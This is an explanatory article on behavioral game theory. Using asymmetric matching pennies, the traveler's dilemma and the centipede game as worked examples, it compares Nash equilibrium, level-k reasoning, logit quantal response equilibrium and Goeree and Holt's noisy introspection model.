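# Noisy Introspection and Quantal Response Equilibrium: Two Accounts of Mistakes in Strategic Choice

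## Games, best responses and mistakes

Quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection are models of how people choose when the result also depends on what others choose, and when people sometimes make mistakes. Both belong to behavioral game theory, the branch of economics that compares the predictions of game theory with what people do, mostly in laboratory experiments with money at stake. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt developed noisy introspection between 1999 and 2004, mainly for games that people play only once. In both models, players are more likely to make a mistake that lowers their payoff a little than one that lowers it a lot. In a quantal response equilibrium, players correctly anticipate each other's mistakes, while under noisy introspection a player's predictions of the other's reasoning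 become less precise with each step. Both models modify an older idea, Nash equilibrium.

A game consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. When there are two players, a matrix holds all of this. One player, Row, picks a row. The other, Column, picks a column without seeing Row's choice. The cell where the two choices meet gives Row's payoff first and Column's second. In 2001 Goeree and Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, reported an experiment with the following game, whose payoffs are in US cents:

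| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

This is an asymmetric version of matching pennies. Row wants the choices to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and Column wants them to differ. The game is asymmetric because a match on Top and Left pays Row 320, four times as much as a match on Bottom and Right.

A player who picks one option for certain uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy gives each option a probability. The expected payoff of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by how likely the other player is to make each choice. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects

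- from Top: 320q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 280q
- from Bottom: 40q + 80(1 − q) = 80 − 40q

A best response is an option with the highest expected payoff under the player's belief about the other. If Row thinks Left and Right equally likely, Top is worth 180 and Bottom 60, so Top is the best response. (Treating cents as payoffs in this way assumes that players care only about their own average earnings, and are indifferent both to risk and to what the other player gets.)

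A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others.

### Solving the game

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium here. At Top and Left, Column would rather have played Right. At Top and Right, Row would rather have played Bottom. At Bottom and Right, Column would rather have played Left, and at Bottom and Left, Row would rather have played Top. Any equilibrium must therefore involve mixing, and a player will mix only if both options have the same expected payoff, because otherwise the player would do better to always choose the option with the higher one.

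If Column plays Left with probability q, Top and Bottom are equally good for Row when 40 + 280q = 80 − 40q, which gives q = 1/8. Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column expects 40p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 40p from Left and 80p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 40p from Right. These are equal when p = 1/2. So in the only Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in eight. On average, Row earns 75 cents and Column earns 60.

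Each player's equilibrium probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. If Row's payoff at Top and Left is x (320 in the matrix), Row's indifference condition is xq = 40, so q = 40/x. When x is 80, the game is ordinary, symmetric matching pennies and Column plays Left half the time. When x rises to 320, Column plays Left one eighth of the time. Oddly, Row plays Top half the time in both cases, because x does not appear in the equation for p.

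If Row leaned towards Top because of the larger prize, Column would always choose Right, and Row would then do better with Bottom. Play can settle only when Column chooses Left so rarely that Row no longer has a reason to prefer Top. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) note in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that row players in laboratory versions of such games nevertheless tend to choose Top more often than Bottom. The own-payoff effect is this tendency to choose an option more often when its own payoff rises, even where the mixed Nash equilibrium implies no change.

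The equilibrium is also fragile. At q = 1/8 Row earns 75 cents from either option, so Row's own payoffs give no reason to split evenly between them. If Column played Left 15 percent of the time instead of 12.5, Top would be worth 82 cents and Bottom 74, and Row's best response would be to always play Top, because a perfect maximizer chooses the option that pays more, however small the difference.

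### Two assumptions in one

Nash equilibrium assumes that players make no errors, meaning that each chooses a best response to his or her beliefs. It also assumes that these beliefs are correct, so Column does what Row expects.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, made the role of the second assumption precise. If every player is rational, knows his or her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium, almost by definition. For mixed strategies, they assume that each player picks one option without randomizing, and that the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about which one. The 1/8 in the example is then Row's conjecture about Column. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that in a two-player game the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other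 is rational and know each other's conjectures. This is a lot to know about the other player, especially a stranger. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players may also reach equilibrium by accident.

The usual explanation for correct beliefs is experience. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, hold that learning has a strong tendency to converge to equilibrium when players have enough practice with similar games. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, was more sceptical. He argued that if players know they will meet again, the whole series is one larger game, and convergence in its parts may have nothing to do with equilibrium in that larger game. Experimenters reduce this problem by randomly pairing each subject with a new partner in every round. In a one-shot game, which people play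 once and without feedback, players have no experience to learn from and can rely only on their own reasoning.

### What she thinks I think

That reasoning returns to its starting point after four steps. Row sees the 320 and is drawn to Top. But Column can see the 320 too, so Column will expect Top and play Right. Then Row should play Bottom. But Column may have foreseen that as well, in which case Column plays Left and Row should have stayed with Top. Each step is a best response to the one before, and game theorists call this iterated reasoning.

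Bernheim, and independently Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what such reasoning implies for players who are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know it, and so on without end. A strategy is rationalizable if a player can defend it with an endless chain of conjectures in which every choice is a best response to the next conjecture down. This requirement is very restrictive in some games, such as the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a whole number of cents from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, and the player who named the higher one also pays the other a fixed penalty of more than one cent. Naming 300 is never a best response, because 299 always does at least as well and sometimes better. Once both players rule out 300, the same argument removes 299, then 298, and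 so on down to 180, the only rationalizable choice. Goeree and Holt doubted that human subjects would reason through so many steps. In asymmetric matching pennies, by contrast, rationalizability excludes nothing, because the circle described in the last paragraph gives all four strategies an endless chain of conjectures. As Crawford and colleagues point out, many of these chains rest on inferences at implausibly high levels, or on beliefs that cycle in an unrealistic way. Reaching the Nash solution of 1/2 and 1/8 therefore requires correct beliefs in addition to rationality and knowledge of rationality.

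The level-k model, proposed in the mid-1990s by Rosemarie Nagel and by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, stops the chain after a few steps. It begins with a naive level 0, which in most applications chooses every option with equal probability. Level 1 best responds to level 0, level 2 best responds to level 1, and so on. Level 0 is mainly level 1's idea of other people, and need not exist in the population. In the running example, a level-1 Row expects Left half the time and plays Top. A level-1 Column expects Top half the time, finds that Left and Right are both worth 60, and can choose between them with equal probability. A level-2 Row expects this and also plays Top, while a level-2 Column expects Top and plays Right. Row switches to Bottom only at level 3. According to Crawford and colleagues, most people are at level 1 or 2, and perhaps some are at level 3. A population divided evenly between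 levels 1 and 2 would play Top every time and Left a quarter of the time, so mistaken beliefs can produce an own-payoff effect without any error in choosing.

The best-known evidence for the level-k model comes from guessing games, in which players name a number between 0 and 100 and the prize goes to whoever is closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds. The Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, but first-time players seldom do. Crawford and colleagues describe spikes in the guesses at 50 multiplied by the target fraction once, twice or three times, or about 33, 22 and 15 when the fraction is two thirds. Errors spread smoothly around a single prediction would not produce these spikes. Researchers who fit the model to data usually let players at level 1 and above make errors, but the players in the model ignore other people's errors when forming beliefs, except that level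 1 responds to the random level 0.

### Trembles and costly mistakes

The other assumption to relax is that players never make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters a good deal.

Mistakes first entered game theory as trembles. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, used them to choose among equilibria. As Econlib explains, each player thinks there is a small probability that someone's hand will slip, and an equilibrium is "trembling-hand perfect" if it still holds when such slips are possible. In Selten's test the trembles shrink towards zero, but a researcher who wants to describe data can keep them at a fixed probability. Suppose a player carries out the best response 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random between two options. The player then chooses the worse option 5 percent of the time, whether that mistake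 costs one cent or three dollars.

The idea that errors depend on payoffs comes from psychology. Louis Thurstone in the 1920s and Duncan Luce in the 1950s modeled experiments in which subjects judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Subjects rarely made mistakes when the difference was large but often did when it was small. Replacing brightness with expected payoff gives a theory of mistakes in games. In Luce's simplest rule, the probability of choosing an option is its payoff divided by the sum of the payoffs of all the options. This rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes its predictions even though the strategic situation stays the same.

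The logit rule avoids both problems. It makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(expected payoff / µ). With two options, 1 and 2, whose expected payoffs are π₁ and π₂,

Pr(1) = exp(π₁/µ) / [exp(π₁/µ) + exp(π₂/µ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(π₁ − π₂)/µ)].

One way to derive the logit choice rule is to suppose that a player sees each expected payoff with a random disturbance added and picks the action whose payoff looks largest. Goeree and colleagues show that independent disturbances from a bell-like distribution called the double exponential give exactly this rule. Normally distributed disturbances give the similar probit rule. The disturbance may be a real misperception or something that matters to the player but that the researcher cannot observe.

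The error parameter µ sets the amount of noise. As µ approaches 0, the probability that the player chooses the better option, the best response, approaches 1. All options become equally likely, regardless of payoffs, as µ grows without limit. Many papers instead use the precision λ = 1/µ, so a high λ means little noise. Because µ is measured in payoff units, here cents, doubling every payoff has the same effect on a logit response as halving µ.

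Row's choice in the running example shows the effect of the parameter. Choosing Bottom instead of Top lowers Row's expected payoff by 320q − 40 cents, where q is the probability Row assigns to Left. The table gives the probability that Row chooses Bottom, the worse option, for three values of q.

| | Left expected 15% of the time (Bottom costs 8 cents) | Left expected 25% of the time (Bottom costs 40 cents) | Left expected 50% of the time (Bottom costs 120 cents) |
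|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, µ = 10 | 31% | 1.8% | below 0.01% |
| Logit, µ = 40 | 45% | 27% | 4.7% |
| Logit, µ = 200 | 49% | 45% | 35% |
| Tremble, 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With µ = 40, Row makes the eight-cent mistake almost half the time and the 120-cent mistake about one time in twenty, so no single tremble rate can reproduce both figures.

Researchers do not observe µ, so they estimate it from subjects' choices. Maximum-likelihood estimation selects the value of µ under which the model gives the full set of observed choices the highest probability. The method needs a rule like the logit, which gives every option a positive probability, because a single observed choice with probability zero would make the likelihood of the whole data set zero.

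The logit rule converts expected payoffs into choice probabilities, but expected payoffs depend on beliefs, and Nash beliefs no longer match actual play once players err. Crawford and colleagues call a model "equilibrium plus noise" if its players make cost-sensitive errors but assume that everyone else plays the equilibrium exactly. In asymmetric matching pennies, Column then expects Top half the time, so Left and Right are both worth 60 cents, and the logit rule gives Left a probability of one half at every µ above zero. Row expects Left only one time in eight, which is badly wrong. If Row noticed, Row would have good reason to choose Top more often, and that would change what Column should expect. Quantal response equilibrium removes this mismatch by requiring each player's choice probabilities to be a noisy response to the other's.

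## Quantal response equilibrium: errors that everyone anticipates correctly

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied to games the statistical models that economists already used for individual decisions. Their players choose based on expected payoffs, with some noise, and assume that the other players do too. "Quantal" means that the choice is among separate options. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player's choice probabilities are a noisy response to the other players' actual probabilities, so everyone has correct beliefs about everyone else's errors.

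### From random disturbances to choice probabilities

The noise comes from the random disturbances already mentioned. Option j, with expected payoff πⱼ, has a disturbed payoff of

πⱼ + µεⱼ

and the player takes the option for which this is highest. The disturbances ε average zero and are independent from one player to the next, and the error parameter µ sets their size. With two options, the player chooses option 1 when π₁ + µε₁ exceeds π₂ + µε₂, which is the same as saying that ε₂ − ε₁ is less than (π₁ − π₂)/µ. Let F(z) be the probability that ε₂ − ε₁ is less than z. Then

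Pr(1) = F((π₁ − π₂)/µ).

This is the player's response function, and its shape depends only on the distribution of the disturbances. If neither disturbance is more likely to be the larger one, F(0) is one half, and the player chooses each option equally often when their payoffs are equal. Some restriction of this kind is necessary, because Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the model can fit any behavior if the disturbances can be chosen freely. Nearly all applications assume that the disturbances are independent across options and have the same distribution.

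The double exponential distribution, also called the extreme-value distribution, gives the logit rule as follows. In this distribution, the probability that a disturbance is below e is exp(−exp(−e)). Write d for (π₁ − π₂)/µ. For a given ε₁, the player chooses option 1 if ε₂ is less than ε₁ + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−ε₁ − d)). It remains to average this over the possible values of ε₁, whose density is exp(−ε₁) · exp(−exp(−ε₁)). Substituting z = exp(−ε₁) turns the average into a simple integral:

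Pr(1) = ∫ exp(−z[1 + exp(−d)]) dz, for z from 0 to infinity, = 1 / [1 + exp(−d)].

That is the logit rule. (In this form the distribution has a mean of about 0.58, not zero, but subtracting the same constant from every disturbance doesn't change which option has the highest total.) With more options, the same steps give each one a probability proportional to exp(πⱼ/µ). µ sets the size of the disturbances, so when µ is 20 cents, the disturbance to each option's payoff has a standard deviation of about 26 cents.

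### Mistakes or hidden payoffs

The disturbances may be misperceptions, in which case Row may judge the value of Top differently the next time. They may instead be parts of the payoff that the analyst cannot see, such as differences in risk aversion, envy and altruism (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey 2005, *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*). In a later survey, Goeree and colleagues describe this second interpretation as the more common one in economics.

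If the disturbances are hidden payoffs, nobody makes an error. Each player knows his or her own disturbances, knows only the probabilities of the other player's, and picks the option that really is best. McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games*, showed that a QRE is equivalent to an equilibrium of a Bayesian game, which is a game with this kind of private information. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in 1973 to explain mixed strategies. A player with a small private reason to prefer one option looks random to an opponent who cannot see the reason. Harsanyi then let the disturbances shrink to zero, whereas a QRE keeps them.

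The two interpretations imply the same choice probabilities, so choice frequencies in a single game cannot distinguish them. They differ on whether a player who picks the lower-paying option has lost anything. Another derivation of the logit rule uses no disturbances and instead assumes that players incur a cost to choose more precisely. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, point out that this derivation needs a particular, somewhat arbitrary cost function.

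### Solving the running example

The expected payoffs in each player's response function depend on the other player's choice probabilities, so a QRE has to satisfy both response functions at once. It is therefore a fixed point, meaning that putting its choice probabilities into the response functions gives the same probabilities back.

In the asymmetric matching pennies game, let p again be the probability that Row plays Top and q the probability that Column plays Left. Top pays Row 320q − 40 cents more than Bottom, and Right pays Column 80p − 40 cents more than Left. If both players use the logit rule with µ = 20, the equilibrium conditions are

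- p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(320q − 40)/20)]
- q = 1 / [1 + exp((80p − 40)/20)]

We can't solve these equations algebraically, so we use trial and error. We pick a trial value for p, use the second equation to find Column's noisy response to it, and then use the first to find Row's noisy response to Column. The trial value is an equilibrium if Row's response equals it.

| Trial probability of Top | Right's advantage over Left | Column's response: Left | Top's advantage over Bottom | Row's response: Top |
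|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 cents | 50.0% | 120.0 cents | 99.8% |
| 70% | 16.0 cents | 31.0% | 59.2 cents | 95.1% |
| 80% | 24.0 cents | 23.1% | 34.1 cents | 84.6% |
| 81.8% | 25.4 cents | 21.9% | 30.1 cents | 81.8% |
| 90% | 32.0 cents | 16.8% | 13.8 cents | 66.5% |
| 100% | 40.0 cents | 11.9% | −1.9 cents | 47.7% |

In the logit equilibrium, Row plays Top 81.8 percent of the time and Column plays Right about 78 percent of the time. These are the only probabilities at which each player's noisy choices match what the other expects. Row still plays Bottom 18 percent of the time, although it pays 30 cents less, and Column plays Left 22 percent of the time, although it pays 25 cents less. Despite these errors, both earn more than in the Nash equilibrium. Row averages 96 cents instead of 75 because the players land on the 320-cent cell more often. Column averages 67 cents instead of 60 because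 the players land on Top-Right or Bottom-Left, the cells where Column earns more, about 68 percent of the time instead of half.

The table also shows the idea behind the existence proof. Row's response in the last column changes smoothly with the trial value, starting above it and finishing below it, so the two must be equal somewhere. McKelvey and Palfrey used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to any number of players and options, to prove that every finite game has a QRE. The theorem requires response functions without jumps. Quantal responses meet this requirement, but exact best responses jump from never playing Top to always playing it as q passes 1/8.

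### Why the larger prize attracts Row

When Row's payoff for a match on Top and Left increases from 80 to 320 cents, the probability that Row plays Top rises from 50 to 82 percent in the logit equilibrium, a change called the own-payoff effect. In the Nash equilibrium, the probability stays at 50 percent.

Row leans towards Top in a QRE because noisy players cannot keep to the Nash probabilities. At those probabilities, Left and Right have the same expected payoff, so a logit Column would play Left half the time rather than one time in eight. Column plays Left less than half the time only if Right has the higher expected payoff, which requires Row to play Top more than half the time. If Column played Left more often, Top would be very attractive to Row, and in a QRE Row's own leaning towards Top keeps Column from doing so.

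In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree and colleagues prove that the effect occurs whenever each player chooses an option more often as its expected payoff rises, whether or not choices follow the logit formula. Suppose Row's prize goes up but Row does not play Top more often. Column then has no reason to play Left less often. With a larger prize and Left at least as likely as before, Top is worth more to Row, so Row must play it more often, which contradicts the supposition. Row therefore plays Top more often, and Column responds by playing Left less often. Nash equilibrium also predicts how Column's behavior changes, but it gets Row's wrong.

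### What happens as the noise disappears

The next table gives the logit equilibrium of the same game for different values of µ.

| µ (cents) | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| no upper limit | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 64% | 49% |
| 100 | 74% | 45% |
| 40 | 84% | 33% |
| 20 | 82% | 22% |
| 10 | 71% | 15% |
| 5 | 62% | 13% |
| 1 | 52% | 13% |
| approaching 0 | 50% | 12.5% |

As the noise falls, Column plays Left less often. Row's probability of playing Top rises to about 85 percent when µ is a little above 30, then falls. When there is a lot of noise, reducing it mostly lets Row go after the 320 cents. When there is little noise, Column reacts so sharply to any excess of Top that Left becomes rare and Top loses most of its advantage. Row's choices alone may therefore not be enough to estimate µ, because a Top frequency of about 71 percent fits both a small µ and a large one,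 and we need Column's choices to tell which it is.

As µ approaches zero, the probabilities in this game approach the Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in any game, if logit equilibria converge as µ goes to zero, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose one option pays a player c cents less than another in the limit. The logit rule makes the worse option about exp(−c/µ) times as likely as the better one, and this ratio goes to zero. So in the limit players use only best responses, and their beliefs are correct, as they are in every QRE.

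For any positive µ, Column's two options do not pay quite the same, so a logit player can mix one eighth and seven eighths between them. Column plays Right seven times as often as Left when Right pays about 1.95µ more, since exp(1.95) is about 7. At µ = 1 this difference is just under two cents, and Row creates it by playing Top 52 percent of the time. As µ shrinks, the payoff difference and the noise shrink together, and their ratio stays close to 1.95.

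### Choosing among several equilibria

Unlike matching pennies, many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and McKelvey and Palfrey used the logit equilibrium to select one. When µ is infinite, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose uniformly at random. The path that the equilibrium follows from there as µ gradually falls toward zero is called the principal branch. In generic games, meaning all except those with special coincidences among the payoffs, this path leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium.

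Goeree and colleagues discuss a coordination game in which two players each choose high or low effort, and the lower of the two efforts determines their joint output. Suppose both earn 120 cents if both choose high effort, a player who chooses low effort earns 60 whatever the other does, and a player who chooses high effort alone earns 20. The game then has three Nash equilibria, in which both choose high, both choose low, or each chooses high 40 percent of the time. At µ = 20 it has a single logit equilibrium, with high effort 94 percent of the time. At µ = 10 it has three, with high effort 99.7, 33 and 2 percent of the time, but only the 99.7 percent equilibrium connects back to uniform play, so the principal branch selects high effort.

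The branch leads to high effort because high effort pays 10 cents more than low effort against an opponent who chooses at random, so the first small reduction in noise makes both players more likely to choose it. High effort takes two units of effort and low effort takes one. If each unit cost another 20 cents, the payoffs would be 80 for joint high effort, 40 for low effort and −20 for high effort alone. Low effort would then be better against a random opponent, and the branch would lead to low effort, even though joint high effort would still be an equilibrium and pay both players more. Friedman and Mauersberger give conditions that determine which equilibrium the branch selects in two-by-two coordination games, and show that the selection holds for many response rules besides the logit.

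The path can be hard to follow. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, explain that the number of logit equilibria at a given µ is generically odd, and that any equilibria away from the principal branch lie on curves connecting two Nash equilibria. The principal branch can also double back, so that µ has to rise for a while before it falls again. A game with a unique Nash equilibrium can still have several logit equilibria at intermediate noise levels, and *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) gives examples that include versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Even so, following the path is practical enough to be a standard way of computing Nash equilibria. The software package Gambit uses this method, and its *Quantal response equilibria* demonstrates it on another asymmetric matching pennies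 game.

### Higher stakes change the prediction

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number does not change its Nash equilibria, because the best options stay the best, but it generally changes a QRE. In the running example, doubling all payoffs while µ stays at 20 cents has the same effect as halving µ to 10 cents, for which the table above gives 71 percent Top and 15 percent Left, instead of 82 and 22 percent. Cutting all payoffs to a tenth of their original size has the same effect as raising µ to 200 cents, and the prediction becomes 64 percent Top and 49 percent Left.

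This applies only to real changes in the stakes. Writing the same payoffs in dollars instead of cents changes nothing, provided that µ becomes 0.20 dollars. Adding the same amount to every payoff also has no effect, because the logit rule depends only on payoff differences. Bland and Turocy show that rescaling a game changes which value of µ produces which probabilities, but not the full set of probabilities that varying µ can produce. Higher stakes therefore move players along the path in the table towards the Nash end. Since Row's probability of Top first rises along that path, a tenfold increase in payoffs can take Row further from the Nash prediction, for example by raising that probability from 64 to 82 percent.

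However, µ may not stay fixed when stakes rise. Goeree and colleagues note in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices did not become less variable as payoffs rose from a few dollars to several hundred. For such cases they suggest disturbances that multiply the payoff instead of adding to it. This gives a power rule, in which the probability of an option is proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power 1/µ, where µ is now a pure number. Doubling all payoffs does not change the choice probabilities, but adding a constant to them does, and the payoffs must be positive.

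### How small errors reinforce one another

In matching pennies, the opponent's response partly offsets a player's errors. If Row plays Top too often, Column plays Right more often, which makes Top less attractive. In other games, an error by one player gives the other a reason to move in the same direction, so a little noise can shift both players' choices far from the Nash equilibrium.

The standard illustration is the traveler's dilemma, in which two travelers claim compensation for lost property. Each claims between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the one who claimed more also pays the other R cents. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180 cents. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), a guide to running the game in class, stresses that this prediction does not depend on the size of R.

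Suppose R is 5 cents, µ is 20, and a player is certain that the other will make the Nash equilibrium claim of 180. The player earns 180 by matching that claim and 175 by claiming anything from 181 to 300. A five-cent loss hardly matters when µ is 20, so the player's logit response is spread almost evenly over the range. The player claims 180 only about 1 percent of the time, and the average claim is about 240.

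When the first player's claims are spread evenly between 180 and 300 cents, the second player can raise their own claim by a cent and earn an extra cent whenever the first player's claim is higher. They lose 2R, here 10 cents, if the increase moves their claim from just below the first player's to just above it, because they then pay the bonus instead of receiving it. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss up to 290 cents, so the logit response favours high claims, with an average of about 259 cents. This makes high claims even safer for the first player. Repeating the process leads to a logit equilibrium with an average claim of about 268 cents, close to the opposite end of the range from the Nash prediction.

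With a larger bonus, R = 50, and the same µ, passing the other player's claim costs 100 cents, and the best reply to evenly spread claims is only 200. The average claim in the logit equilibrium is then about 213 cents, below the midpoint of 240. The two games have the same Nash equilibrium, but the change in R gives them very different logit equilibria. A model that only scattered errors around the Nash prediction would not produce the average of 268 found with the smaller bonus, since even completely random claims average 240. Players claim that much because they anticipate others' errors and so expect high claims. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* points out that with some payoffs and noise levels, almost all claims in the logit equilibrium are near the top.

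### Games played in sequence

*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extends the model to games in which players move in turn and may each make several decisions. It treats each decision as if a separate agent of the player made it, with fresh disturbances each time. When players can see all earlier moves, the equilibrium can be found by working backwards. The last mover responds noisily to known payoffs, the player before responds noisily to the payoffs expected given the last mover's behavior, and so on back to the first move. Because noisy players choose every available move with positive probability, play can reach any point in the game. This removes the old problem of what a player should believe after a move that the equilibrium rules out.

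The centipede game shows the effect of anticipating errors in a sequence of moves. Two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or passing. The four-move version pays players 1 and 2 (40, 10) cents if the first move is to take, (20, 80), (160, 40) and (80, 320) if the game ends at the second, third or fourth move, and (640, 160) if nobody takes. Player 2 should take at the last move, so player 1 should take just before it. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move, so player 1 should take 40 cents at once. In McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 experiment only 7 percent did, and the rate rose to 38, 64 and 75 percent at the later moves among players who got that far.

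Suppose instead that player 2 chooses by the logit rule with µ = 100 cents. At the last move, taking pays 320 and passing pays 160, so player 2 passes by mistake about one time in six. For player 1 at the third move, that small chance of 640 cents makes passing worth 174 cents on average, against 160 for taking. Because player 1 now does better by passing, passing earlier also becomes more attractive to player 2. McKelvey and Palfrey found that the model could account for behavior that researchers had attributed to altruism. Goeree and colleagues also get the rising pattern from the power rule, with fitted rates of 16, 27, 37 and 69 percent. They prefer the power rule here because the stakes double at every move, which under the logit rule should make the final decisions much more precise than they were.

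### Where correct beliefs could come from

QRE relaxes only one of the two assumptions in Nash equilibrium. It allows players to make mistakes but still assumes that they know the exact probability of each choice others might make. In the running example, Column has to believe that Row plays Top 82 percent of the time. To work this out from the payoffs, Column would need to know Row's µ and what Row expects Column to do, which depends on what Row thinks Column expects, and so on without end.

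Players could in principle follow that chain to any depth, assuming the same µ at every step. If the chain converges, it converges to a QRE. In the running example, it converges when µ = 40 but not when µ = 20. In the second case, starting from random play, Row's imagined probability of Top goes to nearly 100 percent for two steps, then to 48 percent for two steps, and then back again, much as exact best responses cycle. This reasoning never reaches the equilibrium at 82 percent. Bland and Turocy note that repeated responses are sure to converge only when there is enough noise. So even unlimited reasoning, a demanding assumption, may not lead players to a QRE.

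Experience is a more plausible source of correct beliefs. A Column player who meets many different Row players, and sees Top about four times in five, can learn to expect this without knowing why it happens. Goeree and colleagues accept that the equilibrium part of the model needs this kind of support, and quote an experimentalist who told them, "I like the QR but not the E." They regard QRE as a model for people who have had a chance to learn, and recommend models of introspection for situations that are new to the players. Someone who plays asymmetric matching pennies once, against a stranger, has to guess how often other people choose Top, because they have never seen others play.

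## Noisy introspection: errors that grow with each step of reasoning

Goeree and colleagues point out that many political and legal conflicts resemble one-shot games, because they are so new that the parties know little or nothing about what others did in similar settings. Each party can only think about what the other will choose, what the other expects it to choose, and so on, and each step is harder than the last. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, compare this to chess, where a player can picture the board after one move and one reply but finds later positions progressively harder.

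Goeree and Holt built a model on this idea in *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (2000; final version published in a journal in 2004). Players make logit responses, as in a logit equilibrium, but their beliefs come from a chain of imagined responses and need not be correct. Each step in the chain is at least as noisy as the one before.

### The chain of responses

Row makes a noisy response, with error parameter µ₀, to a belief about what Column will do. To form that belief, Row imagines Column making a noisy response, with error parameter µ₁, to what Column expects of Row. Row imagines that Column forms this expectation by imagining a noisy response by Row, with error parameter µ₂, and so on. Column reasons the same way, with the roles reversed.

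Let R(µ, b) stand for the logit response, with error parameter µ, to a belief b. A chain with n + 1 responses gives the prediction

R(µ₀, R(µ₁, R(µ₂, … R(µₙ, b) …))),

and the noisy introspection prediction is the limit of this expression as n grows. The error parameters must satisfy µ₀ ≤ µ₁ ≤ µ₂ ≤ … and must increase without limit. Very deep steps are therefore almost pure noise, and an imagined player at that depth chooses nearly at random.

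This general form leaves the whole sequence of error parameters open. To estimate the model, Goeree and Holt used a version with only two parameters,

µₙ = µ · tⁿ,

where µ is the noise in the player's own choice and t, the noise growth factor, is greater than 1. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, write the same model in terms of precision, which they divide by t at each step, and call t the "telescoping" parameter.

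### The running example

In the asymmetric matching pennies game, let µ = 20 cents and t = 4, close to the 4.1 that Goeree and Holt estimated from one-shot games. The error parameters are then 20, 80, 320, 1,280 and so on. By the fourth step, the noise is so large that the choices are almost equally likely, so we can treat play from that step on as uniform and work back to the first step.

| Step | Error parameter | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
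|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and deeper | treated as uniform | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 320 | 59.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 80 | 81.8% | 47.7% |
| 0 (the actual choice) | 20 | 99.6% | 21.9% |

Each percentage is a logit response to the other player's percentage one line higher. At step 2, Row expects Left half the time, which makes Top worth 120 cents more than Bottom. With an error parameter µ of 320, that advantage raises the probability of Top only to 59 percent. At step 1, Column's response to this 59 percent is to play Left 48 percent of the time, because Right is worth only 7 cents more than Left, too little to matter much when µ is 80. At step 0, Row responds to that 48 percent, which makes Top worth 113 cents more than Bottom, and almost always plays Top. Also at step 0, Column expects Top 82 percent of the time, which makes Right worth 25 cents more than Left, and plays Right 78 percent of the time.

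A noisy level-1 player, who responds to uniform play with the same µ of 20, would behave almost like this Row but quite differently from this Column. Level-1 Row plays Top 99.8 percent of the time. Level-1 Column has no reason to prefer either side, so it splits evenly. Column leans towards Right only after considering how the 320 cents will affect Row's choice, which takes a second step of reasoning.

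### Why the starting belief drops out

The chain has to begin with some belief b, but the choice of b makes no difference in the limit. The calculation above started from a uniform belief, and the next table repeats it for Column with two extreme ones. In the first, Row plays Top and Column plays Left for certain. In the second, Row plays Bottom and Column plays Right for certain.

| Responses in the chain | Column plays Right, starting from Top and Left | Column plays Right, starting from Bottom and Right |
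|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 38.0% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 78.1% |

The gap shrinks from 76 percentage points to less than a fifth of a point because each response passes on only part of a difference in beliefs. One more cent of payoff advantage changes a logit choice probability by at most 1/(4µ), which happens when the two options are equally good. Top's advantage changes by 320 cents as the probability of Left rises from 0 to 1, so Row's response passes on at most 320/(4µ) = 80/µ of any difference in beliefs. For Column, the corresponding change is 80 cents, so the limit is 20/µ.

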